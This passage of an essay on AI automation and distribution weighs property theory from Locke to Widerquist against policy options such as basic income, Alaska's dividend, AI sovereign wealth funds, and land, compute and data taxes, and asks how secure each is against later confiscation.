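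This answer works only if someone will hire the day laborer. Locke added that people with no other way to live have a right to what others can spare, and that nobody may use their need to force them into service. Vipra (2025), in *AI automation is enclosure*, counts Locke among the thinkers whose ideas supported enclosure. But Locke thought that nobody could fence off an English common without the consent of all the commoners. Parliament later let the owners of most of the land overrule the rest.

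The philosopher Robert Nozick relaxed Locke's condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people may claim unowned things if this leaves nobody worse off than if the things had stayed unowned. A researcher who invents a drug can refuse to share it, because patients are no worse off than if the drug did not exist. But nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. Nozick believed that market economies pass this test, since people without land can earn more than they could get from open land. If automation pushed wages below that level, the test would fail and owners would owe compensation. They would not owe much, though, because Nozick's baseline is life on unowned land, not life before AI.

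The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to this comparison. Suppose two people each get 10 from land they share. One fences it off, organizes the work better, produces 30 and pays the other 11. Nobody is worse off than before, so Nozick would allow it. But the second person might have organized the work just as well, or the two might have agreed to share the 30. Cohen saw no reason why whoever fences the land first should keep nearly all the gain.

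In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed a compromise in which landowners would keep their land but pay everyone else a ground rent. He argued that farmers own what they add to the land but the earth itself belongs to everyone, and that nobody can separate the two. A 10% tax on inherited property would supply a national fund, which would pay each person £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. A couple starting out could use their payments to buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres. Rich and poor would both receive the money, which Paine considered a right, not charity. Vipra notes that Paine's idea of shared rights in land left out Indigenous people in the Americas.

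Paine's principle was that nobody should be worse off than if they had been born before civilization began. Applied to AI, it would require that nobody be worse off than before AI. The main difficulty with taxing existing land value to fund this is that many landowners paid full price for their land and gained nothing from the original taking. A tax on future increases in land value would be easier to defend, since most of the increases that AI might cause have not happened yet.

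In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist starts from freedom instead of compensation, arguing that a free person must have the power to refuse to work for others. Hunter-gatherers had this power, but people who need an owner's permission to use any land have to serve some owner or go hungry, even if they can choose among employers. Widerquist therefore wants an unconditional income large enough to meet basic needs.

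Critics object that people who refuse to work would live off the work of others. Widerquist answers that everyone else uses land and resources without asking the people they exclude, and should pay for it. Full automation would remove most of the objection, because machines would do the work. People would also no longer need the power to refuse as protection from bad employers, but they might need it against other demands. Someone who depends on a company or an official for food may find it hard to refuse to support a political party, for example.

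### Paying for a basic income

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with or without a job. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, around a tenth of what the US economy produces. Many people would pay as much in extra tax as they received, so the net cost to taxpayers would be smaller. But $12,000 a year is below the official poverty line for a person living alone.

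Automation could make the economy large enough to afford much more, but it would also weaken the tax system. The AI company Anthropic (2026) points out in its economic policy framework that the United States taxes labor considerably more heavily than capital. Suppose a government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of profits. If the labor share falls from 60 percent to 10 percent, revenue drops from 24 percent of national income to 16.5 percent. Revenue would still grow if output doubled, but more people would need support.

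Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) collects ideas from outside economists for replacing this revenue. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest studying taxes on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models produce. These taxes would work best while people still do most of the buying. If AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, a tax on compute might be the only way to collect much of the gain.

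A legislature can create a basic income quickly because the policy needs only a tax and a way to send payments, but a later legislature can cancel it just as quickly.

### How Alaska's legislators cut the dividend

Alaska has come closest to testing a permanent payment to everyone. In 1976, voters created a fund for part of the state's oil income, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received an equal yearly dividend. By 2025 the fund held $83 billion, or about $112,000 per resident, according to Bohrer's *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund* (2025).

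A formula based on the fund's performance originally set the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a multibillion-dollar budget deficit, vetoed close to half of it. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, saying that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", as Peninsula Clarion's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds* reports. In 2018 lawmakers began using the fund's earnings to help balance the budget.

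Under the old formula, each Alaskan would have received a dividend of about $3,800 in 2025, but the actual payment was $1,000. In April 2026 the state House voted for $1,500 (Smith, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, 2026). The final amount was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend, so legislators could cut the payments. The money they kept helped pay for schools and other services, but the cut was hard on poor families because it cost a family of four about $11,200 in 2025 regardless of income. An income tax, which Alaska does not have, would have taken more from the rich.

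Alaska's dividend does not seem to have stopped people from working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. They found no effect on overall employment, while the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. They think that some people worked less but that spending from the dividend created jobs for others. Employment responded more positively in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere, which fits this explanation. But $1,000 a year is too little to live on, so Alaska's experience cannot show how many people would stop working if they could afford to.

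### Public shares in AI companies

In 2026 politicians and AI companies proposed similar funds for AI. The largest is in Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, released in June. Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them so that the tax fell only on AI. The bill's summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that paying out 5 percent a year could give every American a little over $1,000 annually.

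The fund could not sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Large American companies typically pay annual dividends worth 1 to 2 percent of their market value. At 1 percent, the fund could pay each person only about $200 a year. Even at 5 percent, the fund would have to be about 15 times larger to lift a person with no other income out of poverty.

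Sam Altman has suggested a slower transfer, which Gardels describes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Large companies would give a public fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. If the fund kept all these shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and about half after 27. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 2026 proposal from Altman's company, OpenAI, includes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but it leaves policymakers and companies to work out where the money would come from. The proposal describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory."

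In its framework, Anthropic favors individual investment accounts. In 2025 Congress created such accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for those born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to adults, starting with young workers and people in jobs exposed to AI, and to let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. It argues that they must start before unemployment rises, because investments need time to grow. But at 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to only about $2,400 after 18 years, enough to pay out roughly $100 a year. Anthropic accepts that the accounts could not replace lost wages soon. It thinks a basic income or a public fund might become necessary if unemployment rose above all past peaks, but it does not yet recommend either.

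These ideas have some political support. Donald Trump said in June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public", and *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans backed transferring half of AI companies' stock. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). But Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

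### Taxing land, compute and data

Henry George, who predicted that everything produced would go to rent once production needed no labor, wanted governments to tax that rent away. A land value tax applies to what a site would be worth without its buildings or other improvements. Owners cannot respond by reducing the supply of land or moving it abroad, and building on the land does not increase the tax.

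The earlier example of 100 farmers on 100 hectares shows what such a tax could do. AI raised the rent to 3 units per hectare, and a landless worker could earn only 0.5, down from 1.2. If the government taxed 23 percent of the rent and split the money equally, that worker would be back at 1.2. If it taxed all of the rent, everyone would have 3.5. A worker who owned one hectare would pay 3 in tax and get 3 back, so the tax would not drive people with an average-sized plot off their land. Payments would also rise automatically if machines made land more valuable. But they would stay small if compute earned most of the income and needed little land.

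In that case, the public could own some of the compute, as Restrepo suggests. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, each of 100 workers earns 50. If the public owned a tenth of the compute, each person would receive 5 when there are 5,000 units of compute and 495, about ten times the wage, when there are 495,000. A fixed share therefore costs private owners little at first but can support everyone later, as compute grows.

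A government could build data centers and rent them out, or give each person an allotment of compute to use or sell. A person with their own allotment could run an AI model without a company's permission, though the data center's operator could still cut them off.

Vipra proposes a tax on data instead. AI companies would pay a "data rent" for each gigabyte they use in training, even in years when they made no profit, and the money would go only to a basic income. Vipra argues that companies should pay this rent because AI is enclosing people's ability to earn money by thinking, just as landowners enclosed the commons. English enclosure left people with labor to sell, but general automation would not.

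The comparison with enclosure is imperfect because a fence kept commoners off the land, while a translator whom AI has replaced can still translate but may find nobody willing to pay. The translator's situation is closer to that of the handloom weavers, whom nobody compensated. The argument for compensation is stronger where a company trained its model on the translator's own work.

The tax would also have to be very high. If developers trained 100 large models a year, each on 60,000 gigabytes of text, giving every American $1,000 a year would require a tax of nearly $60,000 per gigabyte. Developers would have good reason to train abroad or use less data, and models can already learn some skills without human examples. Vipra recognizes that data would be a poor tax base if training stopped depending on it, and calls the data rent a second-best solution.

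### Is property safer than a payment?

Bargaining theory shows why it matters who can stop a payment. In the example at the start, a landless worker could get 10 alone and an owner could make 80 alone. Together they could produce 100, and the worker received 15. Now suppose the law makes the owner pay the worker 30, whether or not they reach a deal. This raises the worker's outside option, b, from 10 to 40 and lowers the owner's, π, from 80 to 50. The surplus is still 10, so the worker ends up with 45.

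A payment improves the worker's position only to the extent that it would continue without a deal. If the owner can stop paying when talks break down, b is still 10 and π is still 80, so the worker gets 15 in total, even if the owner calls part of it a dividend. If the payment has a 50% chance of continuing after talks break down, b is 25 on average and the worker gets 30.

A basic income can help people bargain with employers, because an employer usually cannot cancel a government payment. It does not help them bargain with the government itself, or with owners powerful enough to control the government.

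People can also lose property they are given as an outside option. In 1887 Congress began dividing tribal land in the United States into individual plots. The government was supposed to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it and had to pay tax on it. By 1934 about 27 million acres, two thirds of the land allotted to individuals, had passed to outsiders. Some owners lost their land because they needed cash or could not pay the tax, and swindlers cheated others out of theirs. The government later broke up the Cherokee Nation's public land as well. In 1908 Congress lifted the remaining limits on selling freedpeople's plots, and speculators bought many of them.

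Shares are even easier to sell. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were soaring and many families were short of money, so they sold their vouchers for the equivalent of $20 or less. Governments can also take savings directly. In 2010, Hungary told people with private pension accounts to move the money to the state or lose future state pension rights. Nearly all of them moved it, about $14 billion in total.

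A ban on selling an asset can protect its owners in hard times. In 1971 Congress settled land claims in Alaska by giving about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion to corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Shareholders still cannot sell their stock to outsiders unless the corporation's shareholders vote to allow it. The rule has kept ownership with Native families, but it also prevents shareholders from selling their stock to raise cash in an emergency.

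Some government payments have lasted longer than most small farms. The US government paid its last Civil War pension in 2020, to a veteran's daughter. Social Security has paid monthly benefits since 1940. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future benefits, so Congress could cut them at any time, but tens of millions of recipients would vote against members who did. This protection depends on elections continuing to matter, just as a landowner's depends on courts and police.

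The table compares the policies by how much they could pay, who could take the income away and what has to happen early.

| Policy | Income without a job | Who could take it away | What to do while workers have leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | $12,000 a year for each adult would cost a tenth of US output | Any later legislature | Pass it, with taxes that do not depend on wages |
| Public wealth fund | About $1,000 a year under Sanders's bill, if companies pay large dividends | Legislators who divert the earnings | Transfer the shares and protect the dividend as well as the fund |
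| Land value tax | Rises with the rent of land | Any later legislature | Value all land and start taxing increases |
| Grants of land | Food and a home, but little cash | Lenders, tax collectors and buyers in hard times | Find suitable land and limit sales |
| Individual shares | Very little at first | Managers, governments and buyers in hard times | Start early so the shares can grow |
| Public compute | A fixed share of a growing total | Whoever controls the data centers | Secure the share while compute is still scarce |
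| Data rent | Depends on how much data developers need | Developers who stop using human data | Start before they stop |

None of these is secure against every threat. A family with a small plot of land, shares it cannot sell and a public pension would be safer than one that relied on only one of them, because nobody could take away all three with one decision.

Timing matters more for some policies than for others. In Mohseni's model, the side that is growing stronger has a reason to break its promises later. Promising to pay a basic income after full automation costs owners nothing today, and they might later resist paying. If they handed over shares now, they would have to take them back to break the deal, which is harder than failing to pay. Governments could also buy a stake, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were moving toward selling shares to the public in mid-2026, according to Fortune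 (2026). The price would already reflect investors' hopes for AI, so governments would come out well ahead only if the companies did better than investors expected.

### Investment, capital flight and state power

Taking half of a company's stock once does not affect investments people have already made, but Sanders's tax would discourage new ones because it would also apply to every new company that reached $200 million in sales. If investors could put $100 million into a startup they expected to be worth $150 million, the tax would leave them with a stake worth $75 million, so they would not invest. A small yearly levy or a tax on land would discourage less investment, although the levy would raise money more slowly.

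Owners can also move abroad to avoid taxes. Sanders's bill would still tax companies that moved their headquarters abroad if their managers ran them from the United States or if most of their shareholders stayed the same, but it could not make investors build their next data center there. The tax scholar David Gamage, whose ideas appear in Anthropic's 2025 collection, would instead tax companies according to where their customers are, so a company could avoid the tax only by giving up those customers. This tax would raise less in a country whose people had lost their wages, because they would spend less.

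A public fund large enough to support everyone would also give great power to the people who ran it. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote half the shares in every large AI company. The president would choose the members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. But a government that captured the commission would control much of the country's AI as well as its police and army, and would depend less on taxpayers. Letting citizens vote their own shares, or dividing the stock among several funds, would make capture harder, but would also make it harder for the public to stop a dangerous project.

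Public ownership could also make governments reluctant to regulate AI, because stricter rules might reduce their citizens' dividends. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Sanders's bill tries to prevent part of this by banning bailouts with the fund's money.

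### Countries that own little AI capital

An American wealth fund would pay only Americans, even though its supporters justify it partly on the grounds that AI learned from the work of all humanity, which implies that people in Kenya or Bolivia deserve a share too. Vipra argues for a data rent on the same basis but leaves open whether people in other countries should get a share. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, and social protection programs cover only 52 percent of the world's people, according to figures that Anthropic cites.

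Countries without AI companies could still tax the use of AI. *Token Taxes* proposes a charge on AI services at the point of sale, which would raise money where people use a model instead of where its servers are. Collecting it could be difficult for a small country. Canada planned to tax the revenue of large technology companies, most of them American, but dropped the tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A poorer country that depended on American AI for its hospitals and banks would have even less power to resist such pressure.

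Rich countries could instead send money abroad. Foreign aid can save lives, but it is a poor outside option because recipients cannot vote in the country that pays them and so have little say in whether it continues. In early 2025, the US government canceled more than 80 percent of its main foreign aid agency's programs within about six weeks.

A country can own AI capital without having any AI companies. Norway's fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Poor countries would struggle to copy it. Paying each person a dollar a day from a fund that earns 4 percent a year would require about $9,100 per person, or about nine years of output in a country that produces $1,000 per person a year.

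Some poor countries have copper, cobalt or good sites for solar power, and could charge the AI industry more for them. They would have to cooperate to avoid undercutting one another.

Unlike most Americans, many people in these countries also have land they already farm. In 2013 the World Bank estimated that only about 10 percent of rural land in Africa was formally registered. Recording the rest would cost far less than building a wealth fund, and would make it harder for a government or company to take the land if automation made it valuable. Unlike the English enclosure awards, the records would need to include people who graze animals or gather wood by custom.
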